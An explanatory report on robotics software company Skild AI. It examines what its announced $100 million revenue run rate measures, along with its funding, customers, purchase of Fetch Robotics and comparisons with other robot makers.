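# Skild AI's $100 million revenue run rate and its robot foundation model

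## What is Skild AI, and what did it announce?

Skild AI is a Pittsburgh company that makes software for controlling robots. On 10 September 2026, it announced that it had reached a revenue run rate of $100 million ten months after its first commercial deployment. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not money earned over twelve months. On 25 August, Skild had released S1, a model that performs a task after a person shows it one video of that task.

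The revenue figure appears in *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, a post on Skild AI's website. Skild says there that it has more than 60 paying customers, in work that includes moving goods, making deliveries, inspecting sites, providing security and preparing food. Bloomberg also reported the figure, and The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* relayed Bloomberg's account the same day, with two details that Skild's post lacks. The software ran on hundreds of robots, and eight companies had been using it earlier in the year. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, described the moment as a move "from an era of demos to an era of deployments". The chip company NVIDIA repeated the figure on its blog. A week later, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026), in the local press, gave it as annual recurring revenue,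 a related term that Skild also uses in its post.

All of these claims originate with Skild. NVIDIA's post is the closest thing to a second source, but NVIDIA is an investor in Skild, supplies the computing that Skild trains its models on, and is using Skild's software to assemble its own products.

Counting back ten months from 10 September puts Skild AI's first commercial deployment in about November 2025, which is a little puzzling given earlier accounts of its revenue. In *Announcing Series C* (2026), a post from January, the company said that revenue had grown from zero to about $30 million in "just a few months in 2025". The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026), a profile of the company from August, gives the period as under six months. A November start would have left less than two months of 2025 to earn $30 million. The $30 million may itself have been a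 yearly rate, or Skild may have had income before the date it now treats as its first commercial deployment. Neither of the company's posts resolves this.

Most of the September post is about the difference between a robot that works in a video and one that works for a customer. A team whose robot succeeds one time in ten can keep filming until it gets a good take, and the clip will look just like one from a robot that hardly ever fails. Skild gives the example of cooking eggs. Its model took a week to cook the first egg, and the team then needed two more months to make it reliable with different eggs and setups. A robot can also be too slow to be useful. On a factory line where robots and people share ten stations, one slow station holds up the rest, so a robot that is 99.9% accurate but ten times too slow is of no use. These warnings are sensible, and they apply equally to the videos Skild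 used to introduce S1.

### The company and its funding

Pathak and Abhinav Gupta, Skild's president, founded the company in 2023. Both were professors at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and members of its Robotics Institute, and both had worked at Facebook's AI research laboratory, according to Lightspeed's *Skild is bringing Generative AI to the real world* (2024), a post by one of Skild's first investors. Gupta had spent four years building up the Facebook laboratory's robotics group. Skild also has offices in the San Francisco Bay Area and in Bengaluru, India.

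Skild sells robot control software and leaves making the robots to other companies, though in April 2026 it bought Zebra Technologies' robotics automation business. Robot makers such as ABB Robotics and Universal Robots are building the software into their machines. Gupta told The Next Web that Skild takes this approach because data is scarce. A language model can learn from text on the internet, but no comparable store of robot movements exists, and no single task or type of robot produces enough examples to train a large model. Skild therefore trains one model on data from as many tasks and machines as it can. The commercial plan follows from the same idea, because every robot in service can supply more data. Gupta wants to start in factories, warehouses and data centres, then move to places such as airports and banks, and finally to private homes.

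Investors have put a lot of money into this plan in a short time. Each valuation below is the price that investors in that round put on the whole company.

- Between July 2023 and July 2024, the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Sequoia led a first, "seed" round of $14.5 million.
- On 9 July 2024, Skild announced $300 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Skild AI's *Announcing our $300M Series A Funding* (2024) names Lightspeed, Coatue, SoftBank and Jeff Bezos as the leaders of the round.
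- In May 2025, Skild raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.7 billion. SoftBank led, according to data from the research firm PitchBook that Gülen (2025), in *SoftBank and Nvidia eye $1B+ Skild AI investment*, reported.
- On 14 January 2026, Skild announced about $1.4 billion at a valuation of more than $14 billion. SoftBank led again, and NVIDIA, Macquarie and Bezos took part. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) put the new valuation at more than triple that of seven months before.

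The four rounds add up to about $2.2 billion, in line with the "over $2 billion" that Crow reports. The trade press article *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026) gives a lower total of nearly $1.7 billion, which is the sum without the 2025 round.

SoftBank, like NVIDIA, has more than one interest in Skild's success. In October 2025 it agreed to buy ABB's robotics business for $5.4 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia and SoftBank to invest $1B in robotic brains startup Skild AI*, 2025). ABB Robotics announced its partnership with Skild in March 2026.

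Skild's January valuation is about 140 times the yearly revenue rate it announced eight months later. Investors were plainly paying for what they expect the company to become, and they have treated its closest rival the same way. Physical Intelligence, founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley, also makes models for other companies' robots. In October 2026 it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion. It had no revenue yet, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). This is why any substantial revenue from general-purpose robot software is news.

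### How robots usually learn a job

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to pack boxes. The arm has to put two mugs, a book and a bag of coffee into an open carton.

Traditionally, an engineer programs every movement. For each item, the engineer specifies where the gripper should close, how high the arm should lift, what path it should take to the carton and where it should let go. This works well as long as the mugs and the carton are always in the same places. If the carton arrives ten centimetres to the left, the arm drops a mug on the table. Factories have used robots this way for decades by tightly controlling the surroundings, but someone has to reprogram the robot when the product or the layout changes.

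The newer method is to have the arm learn from examples. Its controller is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in camera images and outputs movements, and roboticists call such a controller a policy. To produce the examples, a person operates the arm, which is known as teleoperation, and packs the box repeatedly while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the weights until the network produces similar movements from similar images. If the recordings include cartons in slightly different positions, the trained policy can handle a carton that is slightly out of place.

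A robot trained to pack a box cannot fold a towel until an operator records new training data for that task. In *Introducing S1*, Skild AI says a robust policy for a moderately complex task needs tens to hundreds of hours of data, recorded in the conditions where the robot will work. Skild sells a product meant to address this problem, so it has an incentive to emphasize it.

A robot foundation model is an attempt to share that cost among many jobs. It is a large neural network that developers train on varied robot and human data, so that it can serve many tasks or many robots. The training has two stages:

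- Pre-training is the first, broad stage, which the developer carries out once. The model might see countless examples of grasping, lifting, pouring and stacking without ever seeing this particular carton.
- Post-training, or fine-tuning, comes afterwards and changes the weights again for one particular job. Here the operator records the packing of mugs and books, and the model, which already has some command of grasping and lifting, learns to pack the box.

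Physical Intelligence takes a similar approach. In October 2026, it opened its latest models to outside developers, who can upload their own data, fine-tune a model on it and run the result on their own robots.

The data come from several sources, and Pathak described four of them to Wessling, each with a drawback. Teleoperation gives the best data because they come straight from a robot, but collecting them is slow. Videos of people at work are plentiful and varied, but human hands differ from robot grippers. Simulation lets a virtual robot practise at enormous scale, though the virtual world never quite matches the real one. People can also do tasks in gloves that record their hands, which is somewhat faster than teleoperation but produces data somewhat less like a robot's own. In January, Skild said it used simulation and internet video for pre-training, and data from teleoperation and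 customer deployments for post-training. By August, Pathak was describing a pre-training mix of human video and glove or teleoperation data.

Skild itself questions how much pre-training helps. It cites a 2026 paper by Steven Oh and colleagues, including Pathak, which found that a policy trained from scratch can match the peak performance of a post-trained foundation model given enough data for the task. Pre-training may therefore add little if the operator is going to record hundreds of hours of box-packing anyway. Skild concludes that the main purpose of pre-training must be to let a model learn a new task from one or a few examples without post-training, which is its aim for S1.

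A model that can do many tasks also needs to be told which one to do, usually with a written instruction. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a sentence such as "put the mugs in the box, then the book", and outputs movements. This is usually enough for a simple request, but the sentence doesn't specify whether the mugs should stand upright, whether the book goes flat on top of them or down the side, or how hard to press the coffee bag to make it fit. S1 takes a video of the task instead of a sentence, and the video contains those details.

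The last basic term is embodiment, the particular body that a model controls. A single arm bolted to a table, a humanoid and a four-legged machine with a gripper on its back might all pack the same carton, but they have different joints and reach, and they see the carton from different heights. A command that bends one robot's elbow may have no equivalent in another, so developers have usually built a separate controller for each type of robot. Skild wants one model to control them all. According to NVIDIA, the company trained its model in simulation on thousands of virtual robots, including humanoids, four-legged machines and arms, so that the model could not simply memorise one body.

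### The Skild Brain and S1

The Skild Brain is the control software Skild sells, whichever version of the underlying model it uses. By July 2025, the company was showing it publicly in videos of robots picking up dishes and climbing stairs. S1 is the newest model, and it was 16 days old when Skild announced the revenue figure.

In its September post, Skild mostly uses the names "the Skild Brain" and "S1" for different projects. It is deploying the Skild Brain with NVIDIA and the manufacturer Foxconn, on two-armed robots that assemble NVIDIA's computing systems. It is "working towards deploying S1" with Sumitomo Wiring Systems, a Japanese maker of wire harnesses, and piloting S1 in commercial kitchens with the trading house Mitsui. But Gupta has called the NVIDIA factory the best example of S1's tests with customers. He also told Crow that S1 should be ready to install in 2027, though Skild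 said when it introduced the model in August that S1 was "already at work with our commercial partners". Both statements can be true if tests and pilots count as work.

Skild had been signing up customers for most of a year before it released the model that learns from one video. For most of that time, it had only an earlier version of the Skild Brain to sell. Press coverage has been less careful to separate the two. The Next Web reported in its headline that Skild reached $100 million by selling "a brain that learns from one video".

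## What does a $100 million revenue run rate measure?

There are four common ways to put a number on a company's sales, and they can give very different results for the same business.

- Recognised revenue is the money a company has earned in a stated period by delivering goods or services. It is the figure in a company's accounts, and accounting rules govern which sales count and when.
- A revenue run rate is one month's revenue × 12, or one quarter's revenue × 4.
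- Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of contracts that the company expects to keep paying: the monthly fee × 12, added up over all current contracts. Companies usually leave out one-off charges such as installation.
- The value of signed contracts, which companies often call an order book, is everything that customers have agreed to pay over the full term: the yearly fee × the number of years, plus any one-off charges. It can include goods that the company has not yet made.

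Standard accounting rules do not define run rate or ARR, so each company chooses its own method for those.

Real prices show how far apart the four can be. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company that makes a humanoid robot called Digit, set out its planned prices in a securities filing in September 2026. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, an article in the trade publication The Robot Report, summarised them. A customer can rent a Digit for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Or the customer can buy one for about $200,000, pay another $20,000 for deployment, and then pay about $36,000 each year for maintenance and software. Suppose one customer rents a robot for three years, another buys one with three years of maintenance, and both robots start work on 1 November. If Agility counts the purchase price and the deployment fees in November,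 the two deals look like this:

| Measure | Rented robot | Purchased robot |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue recognised by 31 December | $42,000 | $226,000 |
| Run rate based on November | $402,000 | $2,676,000 |
| Run rate based on December | $102,000 | $36,000 |
| ARR | $102,000 | $36,000 |
| Signed contract | $331,000 | $328,000 |

For the purchased robot, the November run rate is 74 times the income that will continue. Agility's accounts for 2025 contain a sale that could have inflated a run rate in this way. Sankar (2026), who analysed the filing in *Agility Robotics* for the venture capital firm Dynamo, reports that one investor ordered five robots and that Agility recognised $1,040,360 from that investor during the year. If all of it had fallen in one month, that month's run rate would have been at least $12.5 million, compared with revenue of $1.8 million for the whole of 2025.

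### What Skild's figure could mean

A run rate of $100 million a year is about $8.3 million a month. Skild's total revenue in the ten months before the announcement depends on how its monthly revenue grew. If it rose in a straight line from zero, the monthly average was half the final amount, and the total was ½ × 10 × $8.3 million, or about $42 million. If it instead doubled every two months to reach the same run rate, most of the growth came late and the total was only about $23 million. Skild has published no monthly figures that would show which is closer.

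Skild is also inconsistent about which measure it is using. Its September post reports crossing "$100M ARR" in the subtitle, but $100 million in "annual revenue run rate" in the first sentence. NVIDIA used the second term. Bloomberg, according to The Next Web, used "recurring revenue run-rate", which combines the two.

Run rate and ARR would be nearly the same if every customer paid a fixed monthly subscription. But Skild AI stresses in the same post that deploying a robot also involves installing it and fitting it into the customer's process, and a customer might pay for that work only once. If $2 million of the latest month's $8.3 million in revenue were one-off fees, the run rate would still be $100 million, but ARR would be $76 million.

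Some companies include contracts in ARR as soon as the customer signs, before any robot is running. If Skild does this, it may not yet be receiving $8.3 million a month. Skild announced that it had crossed the threshold "today", 10 September, which fits a running total of contracts slightly better than a calendar month's revenue, though that may be reading too much into one word. Skild may also be using "ARR" loosely, since some companies use the letters for "annualised run rate".

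Skild has not published how it calculated the $100 million figure, so nobody outside the company can determine exactly what it measures. Outsiders would need to know which period's revenue Skild scaled up to a full year, whether it included one-off charges, and whether it counted contracts for robots that were not yet working.

The word "recurring" also implies that customers will stay. Skild's first commercial deployment was only ten months old, so a customer who signed a one-year contract when it began would not yet have had to decide whether to renew. Sankar's analysis of Agility shows why renewal can't be assumed, even when a robot works. At $8,500 a month, a Digit robot that works one shift five days a week costs its customer about $49 an hour, compared with roughly $24 to $28 for a warehouse worker. The robot breaks even at around two shifts. A customer who runs only one shift will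 keep paying until the contract ends and may then return the robot. Skild's prices are not public, so we can't make the same calculation for its customers.

Some of the $100 million may have come from a business that Skild bought. The Next Web pointed out that Bloomberg's report didn't mention Skild's April purchase of Zebra Technologies' robotics automation business. Revenue from an acquired business counts toward the run rate from the day the deal closes, even if the buyer has won no new customers. The effect looks small here, since Skild attributes 4% of its revenue to "Fetch solutions", apparently the warehouse robots that came with the Zebra business, and 4% of the run rate is $4 million a year.

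### The earlier $30 million

In its January post, Skild AI called the $30 million "live revenue", which is not a standard accounting term, and reporters interpreted it in different ways. SiliconANGLE's *Robot software startup Skild AI raises $1.4B round* (2026), published the same day, described it as annualised revenue, meaning a yearly rate. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Skild AI Raises $1.4 Billion as Investors Chase General-Purpose Robotics* said the company recorded roughly $30 million within a few months, which sounds like money earned. The Next Web also treated it as money earned, writing in September that Skild's president, Abhinav Gupta, had told it in August that 2025 revenue was around $30 million.

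These can't all be right if the first commercial deployment was in about November 2025. To earn $30 million in November and December, Skild would have needed an average of $15 million a month, a run rate of $180 million. Its run rate would then have had to fall by almost half to reach $100 million in September, even though the company was celebrating its growth at the time.

An earlier start does not fully solve the problem. Spread evenly over six months, the longest period consistent with The Next Web's August profile, $30 million is a yearly rate of $60 million. But Skild said that revenue grew from zero. If it grew in a straight line, it must have reached $10 million a month by December to total $30 million. That is a yearly rate of $120 million, again higher than the September figure. The figures would be consistent if a large part of the 2025 revenue came from one-off payments, such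 as development projects for a few big customers. The $30 million would then be a poor guide to Skild's continuing business.

SiliconANGLE's reading avoids these problems. A yearly rate of $30 million is $2.5 million a month, which a company could plausibly reach about two months after its first commercial deployment. This reading also fits the later figure. If Skild's yearly rate had risen in a straight line from zero in November to $100 million in September, it would have been a little over $20 million in mid-January, so $30 million is only somewhat ahead of the line. Actual revenue in 2025 would then have been far below $30 million, perhaps $2 million or $3 million.

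The annualised reading is much more likely, though The Next Web's report of what Gupta said is the main evidence against it. The August profile gives the number in the reporter's words rather than quoting Gupta, so a yearly rate may have been misreported as a year's revenue. Skild could settle the question by clarifying the figure.

It is also the only reading that gives a meaningful growth rate, because it compares one yearly rate with another. On this reading, the rate rose from $30 million in mid-January to $100 million on 10 September. That is 3.3 times as much in about eight months, or growth of roughly 16% a month, which doubles the rate every four and a half months. The comparison still assumes that Skild calculated "live revenue" in January the same way as its run rate in September.

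### What other robot companies report

FieldAI, a Californian company founded in 2023, is one of the closest comparisons to Skild. It also sells software meant to control many kinds of robot, including humanoids, drones and robot dogs, and makes no robots itself. In June 2026 it said it had passed $100 million in revenue and customer contracts, according to HedgeCo.Net's *FieldAI Was Reported to Be Raising $700 Million* (2026). By October the total was above $135 million, according to a Business Insider report that cited an unnamed person familiar with FieldAI's fundraising and was relayed by IT之家's *“机器人通用大脑”受追捧* (2026).

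FieldAI's $100 million and Skild's $100 million measure different things. FieldAI adds money it has earned to money that customers have promised, possibly over several years. If the whole $135 million were three-year contracts, it would represent $45 million a year. The total also tends to rise even when business is flat, because each new contract adds to it and nothing is subtracted as time passes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M*, described Skild's measure as stricter. That is fair if Skild's figure really is a run rate, but would be less clearly so if Skild were counting contracts for robots that had not started work.

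With Agility's filing, we can see both kinds of number for one company. Agility joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 5 November 2026 by merging with a listed shell company. *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* (Deutscher, 2026) reported at the time that Agility had more than $300 million of "pre-orders" for its next robot, Digit 5. In the filing, Agility explains that these orders are a single three-year rental contract for 1,000 robots, which depends on the company meeting milestones and specifications. The buyer is a related party, meaning it has some other connection to Agility, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility has built about ten Digit 5s and plans to offer early access in the first half of 2027.

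If Agility delivers all 1,000 robots at $8,500 a month each, the contract will bring in $102 million a year, almost exactly Skild's run rate. Agility's reported revenue will be slightly lower, because it must deduct the value of the warrants (rights to buy its shares) that it is giving the buyer as the robots go into service.

Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, or about $350,000 at a yearly rate. It sold no robots in those six months. An investor could therefore hear Agility described in 2026 as a company with a $300 million order book, a $102 million subscription business or about $350,000 in annualized revenue. In the fine print of its investor presentation, Agility warned that the order figure "is not a measure of current period revenue", GeekWire reported.

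The filing also includes details about customers that private companies do not have to disclose. Sankar found that $1.1 million of Agility's $1.8 million in 2025 sales came from related parties, mainly the investor who ordered five robots. Some of Skild's customers are also investors, most obviously NVIDIA, but Skild has not said how much of the $100 million they pay.

Two Chinese makers of humanoid robots publish accounts as listed companies. Unitree, which listed in Shanghai in August 2026, had revenue of 1.817 billion yuan (about $270 million) in the first nine months of the year, according to *美国版宇树，亏麻了* (易, 2026), an article by the Chinese business site Huxiu. That was 56% more than a year earlier. UBTech, listed in Hong Kong, had revenue of 1.269 billion yuan (about $189 million) in the first half.

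In the third quarter, Unitree's revenue was 665 million yuan, or about $99 million. So Unitree earned in three months roughly what Skild would earn in a year at its September rate. But Unitree sells machines, and a customer who buys one robot doesn't have to pay again next year. Research and education accounted for 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial uses for only 9%. Skild says it is selling to warehouses, factories and data centres, and such sales would be better evidence that robots can do useful work.

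The best ARR comparison is Locus Robotics, an American maker of warehouse robots. Its ARR was $180 million in June 2026, according to *$339M/year Tesla Optimus-ification of European factories* by the research firm Sacra. Sacra also estimates that the German company Agile Robots had revenue of $339 million in 2025. Agile sells robot arms together with the work of installing them and training them for specific jobs.

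The table shows each figure as a yearly rate where possible. Unitree's rate is based on the third quarter, and Agility's and UBTech's rates are based on the first half of the year. Yuan amounts are converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Published or reported figure | Kind of figure | Yearly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | $100 million, September 2026 | Run rate or ARR, method unpublished | $100 million | Skild AI |
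| FieldAI | Over $135 million, October 2026 | Revenue plus contracts | Unknown | Stanciuc |
| Locus Robotics | $180 million, June 2026 | ARR | $180 million | Sacra |
| Agile Robots | $339 million, 2025 | Estimated revenue | $339 million | Sacra |
| Unitree | $270 million, first nine months of 2026 | Recognised revenue | $400 million | 易 |
| UBTech | $189 million, first half of 2026 | Recognised revenue | $380 million | 易 |
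| Agility Robotics | $174,362, first half of 2026 | Recognised revenue | $350,000 | Nexithon Technologies |

Physical Intelligence is missing because it reportedly still had no revenue in October. The American humanoid makers Figure, Apptronik and 1X are private and had not disclosed their finances when Crowe wrote in September.

Skild's $100 million is therefore not large for a robotics company. Locus has more recurring revenue, from a narrower product. Skild is unusual in combining that amount with a general-purpose model and a ten-month commercial history. FieldAI is the only similar company in the table, and its published total can't be compared with Skild's.

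### Valuation multiples

Investors often divide a company's valuation by its yearly revenue to see how much they are paying for each dollar of sales. Skild's multiple is about 140 using its September run rate, but 467 using the $30 million in revenue it reported when it raised money in January. The higher multiple is closer to the deal investors made, because the lower one combines a January valuation with September revenue. The valuation would probably change if Skild raised money again.

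Mismatched dates are a common problem with these ratios. Sacra gives Locus a multiple of about 20, based on a $2 billion valuation from 2022. But dividing that valuation by Locus's June 2026 ARR of $180 million gives about 11, so Sacra presumably used an older revenue figure.

The choice of revenue measure matters just as much. FieldAI's planned valuation of $10 billion is 74 times its $135 million, which makes it look about half as expensive as Skild. If that $135 million were the total value of three-year contracts, yearly revenue would be $45 million and the multiple would be 222, making FieldAI look more expensive than Skild. For Agility, Crowe divided the $2.5 billion valuation by 2025 revenue and got roughly 1,400. Using the annualized revenue from the first half of 2026 gives about 7,200. When revenue is this small, the multiple depends mostly on whether a few robots sold in the chosen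 period.

Skild's $14 billion valuation is less reliable than it looks. Investors bought about a tenth of the company in January, and the $14 billion figure applies the price they paid to every share. Such investors often receive protections that founders and employees lack, such as the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company, so an ordinary share may be worth less than they paid.

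A valuation of 140 times revenue could also fall quickly as a multiple. If Skild's revenue kept growing as fast as it apparently did between January and September, the run rate would reach about $330 million in May 2027, and the same valuation would be 42 times revenue. Skild has not published its costs, so revenue growth alone would not show whether it was a good business. Among other robot makers, Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan, about $58 million, in the first nine months of 2026, while Agility's cost of goods sold in 2025 was two and a half times its sales.

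## Who are Skild's customers, and what do they pay for?

Skild has published a customer count and a few names, but no full list. In its September post, the company claims more than 60 "paying customers". NVIDIA gives the same number but calls them "deployment partnerships", and The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Skild's software runs on robots at more than 60 companies. All three probably mean the same group, but the descriptions aren't equivalent. A company that pays for a three-month trial is a paying customer even if the trial fails, and a robot maker that tests the software for free could be a deployment partner. Only The Next Web's description implies that every company has a robot working with Skild's software.

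Skild's customer count has risen at least sevenfold from the eight it had at some point earlier in 2026, while its annual revenue rate apparently rose 3.3-fold between January and September. If those eight customers accounted for all of the $30 million that Skild reported in January, they paid an average of $3.75 million a year each, compared with at most $1.7 million in September. The comparison is rough because the count of eight may not date from January. A falling average would be consistent with Skild starting with a few big projects and then adding smaller customers, or with it gaining many small customers through the company it bought in the spring.

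Skild gives only two revenue shares, 10% for "mobility" and 4% for "Fetch solutions", or $10 million and $4 million a year at the September rate. It doesn't define mobility, which presumably means software for moving a robot from place to place, as when a four-legged robot patrols a site, rather than software for handling objects. Fetch's warehouse robots also move around, so the 4% could be part of the 10%. Skild doesn't break down the rest of its revenue, which is 90% of the total if the two overlap and 86% if they don't.

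Most of that remainder probably comes from robots that pick things up and work on them. Among the kinds of work Skild lists, making deliveries, inspecting sites and providing security mainly require a robot to get around, so they would account for the $10 million. Most of the other $86 million to $90 million would then come from moving goods, preparing food and factory assembly.

### Named customers and partners

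The best-documented site is in Houston, where Foxconn assembles server racks for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In one task NVIDIA describes, a two-armed robot installs a busbar (a metal bar that distributes power) and fastens 16 screws.

Accounts of the project's progress have changed over the year. On 16 March, Sriram reported for Reuters that the companies called it an early commercial deployment. In a press release the same day, Skild AI (2026) said only that it was "planning to ship" its software to the production lines. By August, The Next Web was reporting that the software was running on them, and in September Skild wrote that it was "deploying" there. None of these accounts specifies whether NVIDIA or Foxconn pays Skild, or how much.

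Skild announced the $30 million in January, two months before the press release, so that early revenue can't have come from Houston unless one of the two companies was already paying for development work. Most of it must have come from customers that Skild has not named. The Next Web's August profile mentions several wiring and construction firms, and Pathak has described cafes in Japan and warehouses in the United States.

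The table shows the relationships that Skild or its executives have made public.

| Company or site | Work | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn and NVIDIA, Houston | Assembling servers | Commercial deployment under way, payer unstated | Skild AI |
| Mitsui | Commercial kitchens | Pilot | Skild AI |
| Sumitomo Wiring Systems | Making wire harnesses | Planned | Skild AI |
| ABB Robotics | Adding the Skild Brain to its robots | Distribution partner | Skild AI |
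| Universal Robots | Adding the Skild Brain to its robot arms | Distribution partner | Skild AI |
| Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) | Adding the Skild Brain to its mobile robots | Distribution partner | The Next Web |
| LaGuardia Airport, New York | Unstated | Trial or deployment | The Next Web |
| Pittsburgh International Airport | Unstated | In use, terms unstated | Crow |
| Cafes in Tokyo | Unstated | In use, terms unstated | Crow |

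Houston is the only entry that looks like a paying deployment, though only the word "commercial" suggests that the customer is paying. Mitsui's supply chains serve 1.4 million meals a day in Japan, so that pilot could lead to a very large contract, but a pilot may involve only a few robots. The Next Web's profile describes the LaGuardia project as a "trial" in one paragraph and as "deployed" in another.

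The three robot makers could matter more than any single customer, because Skild could collect a fee on each machine they sell without finding the buyer itself. Pathak told Sriram that such companies already have "hundreds of thousands of robots deployed", which would give Skild "a path to extreme scalability". But the three probably account for little of the $100 million. In September, six months after Skild announced the partnerships, its software was still running on hundreds of robots in total, and Skild mentioned none of the three in its post about the revenue milestone.

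### The purchase of Fetch Robotics

"Fetch solutions" are warehouse robots and software that Skild bought from Zebra Technologies, an American company best known for barcode scanners and label printers. Melonee Wise founded Fetch Robotics in 2014. It was an early maker of autonomous mobile robots, which carry goods around a warehouse without following fixed tracks. Zebra owned 5% of Fetch and bought the rest in July 2021. *Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra* (Oitzman, 2026) puts the price at $291 million.

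Four years later, on 9 December 2025, Zebra decided to sell the business or close it. It expected one-time charges of up to $80 million, including about $60 million from writing down assets, according to a filing quoted in *Zebra Technologies announces plan to ‘dispose or exit’ robotics automation business unit* (Culverhouse, 2025). It also expected to save at least $20 million a year before tax. Zebra said it wanted to concentrate on its main products, including scanners, printers and machine vision. It may also have been disappointed by the size of the market. Sales of autonomous mobile robots exceeded $4 billion a year, but Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis told Culverhouse's publication that the segment Fetch served was worth only a few hundred million.

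Skild and Zebra announced the sale on 15 April 2026. Their joint statement, published by Zebra Technologies, said that Zebra had received cash and a stake in Skild but gave no amounts. Zebra Technologies' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report from May, has the details. The sale had closed on 27 March for a total of $20 million:

- $9 million in cash
- $9 million in the form of a long-term investment, evidently the stake in Skild
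- $2 million in escrow, which a third party holds in case Skild makes a claim against Zebra under the contract

Skild therefore paid about 7% of what Fetch had cost Zebra. The stake is roughly 0.06% of Skild if the two companies used January's $14 billion valuation. Zebra recorded a $5 million gain on the sale, presumably because it had already written down most of the unit's value.

Pathak told Oitzman that Skild made the purchase mainly for the Fetch team, which had years of experience deploying robots. It is unclear how much of the team was left. Zebra had announced its exit four months earlier, and Oitzman thought many people had probably gone. Skild also took over the robots already in customers' warehouses, promised to support them, and said it would sell new ones, so at least one part of its business involves selling hardware.

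The other main asset was Symmetry, software that divides warehouse work between robots and people who wear Zebra's devices. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Skild AI Acquires Zebra Technologies’ Robotics Automation Unit* (2026), Pathak said Skild would use Zebra's fleet software to control large groups of robots, up to a whole warehouse. This would fill a gap in what Skild sells, because the Skild Brain controls a robot's movements but doesn't decide which robot should fetch which box. Skild AI (2026) adds that warehouse work will supply more varied data for training its model.

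Skild paid five times yearly sales for the Fetch business, which had revenue of $4 million a year. Investors' January valuation of Skild itself was 140 times its yearly sales. Fetch may still not have been a bargain, because if Zebra's $20 million in yearly savings was net of the sales it would lose, the unit had been losing at least that much every year. Skild may have cut those costs since, or it may be accepting losses to keep the team.

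Skild has not said whether Fetch's customers are among the 60. It includes Fetch's sales in its revenue, so it would be natural to count the buyers too. Including Fetch could change the customer count far more than the revenue. Suppose 30 of the 60 customers came with Fetch, which is plausible for a business that started in 2014. They would pay an average of about $130,000 a year each, and the other 30 would pay $3.2 million each. Skild's own sales would then have taken it from eight customers to 30 rather than 60, which is still fast growth.

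### Revenue per customer and per robot

Dividing $100 million by 60 customers gives an average of about $1.7 million each. The number of robots is less certain, because "hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 900. The table shows what different totals would imply. A single shift is eight hours a day, five days a week, and the last column assumes the robot never stops.

| Robots in service | Robots per customer | Yearly revenue per robot | Per hour, one shift | Per hour, non-stop |
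|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | $500,000 | $240 | $57 |
| 500 | 8 | $200,000 | $96 | $23 |
| 900 | 15 | $111,000 | $53 | $13 |

These figures are high for software. Agility Robotics plans to rent out its humanoid for $102,000 a year, a price that includes the robot. Even with 900 robots in service, Skild would be taking in more than that per robot, and other companies make most of those robots.

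A better comparison is the $36,000 or so per robot that Agility plans to charge each year for maintenance and software after a customer has bought the robot. At that price, 200 robots would bring in about $7 million a year and 900 about $32 million. Reaching $100 million would take about 2,800 robots. So Skild either charges several times as much as Agility for its software or earns much of its revenue in other ways.

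Skild's announcements don't include prices that would settle this. *Skild AI*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, describes a business that licenses the Skild Brain to robot makers and other companies over the cloud, with extra software modules for uses such as security and inspection. That sounds like a subscription business, in which revenue should rise roughly in line with the number of robots. The numbers above don't fit that description very well.

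The gap has several possible explanations, all of them inferences. Skild probably charges for installation. At Agility's price of $25,000 a robot, installing 900 robots would bring in $22.5 million in total. A factory assembly station could cost much more to set up than a robot that carries boxes.

Skild may also sell complete systems, buying arms and grippers from other companies and charging the customer for the whole package. It already sells Fetch robots. This kind of revenue is worth less to Skild than software revenue because much of it goes to the hardware makers.

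Development fees could make an even bigger difference. A manufacturer might pay Skild to work out how to automate a difficult process before any robot goes into service. Sumitomo's wire harness work is one such process, which Skild says people had considered "impossible" to automate. A development contract could be worth millions of dollars without adding any working robots. Whether Sumitomo is paying for the work is not public.

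Finally, the $100 million may include contracts for robots that are not yet working, or minimum licence fees that robot makers pay in advance. The "hundreds" may also exclude the Fetch robots if they still run their older software, but those robots bring in only 4% of revenue, so leaving them out would explain very little of the gap between revenue and robot count.

Hardware sales and development fees seem a more likely source of the revenue than software priced at several hundred thousand dollars per robot. At 200 robots, customers would be paying $57 an hour per robot even if the machines ran day and night. That is about twice the cost of a warehouse worker, and few customers would pay it for software alone unless each robot did the work of several people. If the revenue does come largely from hardware and development, customers pay a good part of the $100 million only once, and Skild will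 have to keep finding new projects to replace it.

The average of $1.7 million per customer could also be misleading. If one customer paid $40 million a year, the other 59 would average about $1 million. NVIDIA, one of Skild's investors, is among the most obvious candidates for such a contract.

### Investors who are also partners

NVIDIA is an investor in Skild, its supplier and a user of its software. According to Skild's March press release, the finished software runs on NVIDIA's Jetson computers, so NVIDIA may sell more of them as Skild's software goes into more robots.

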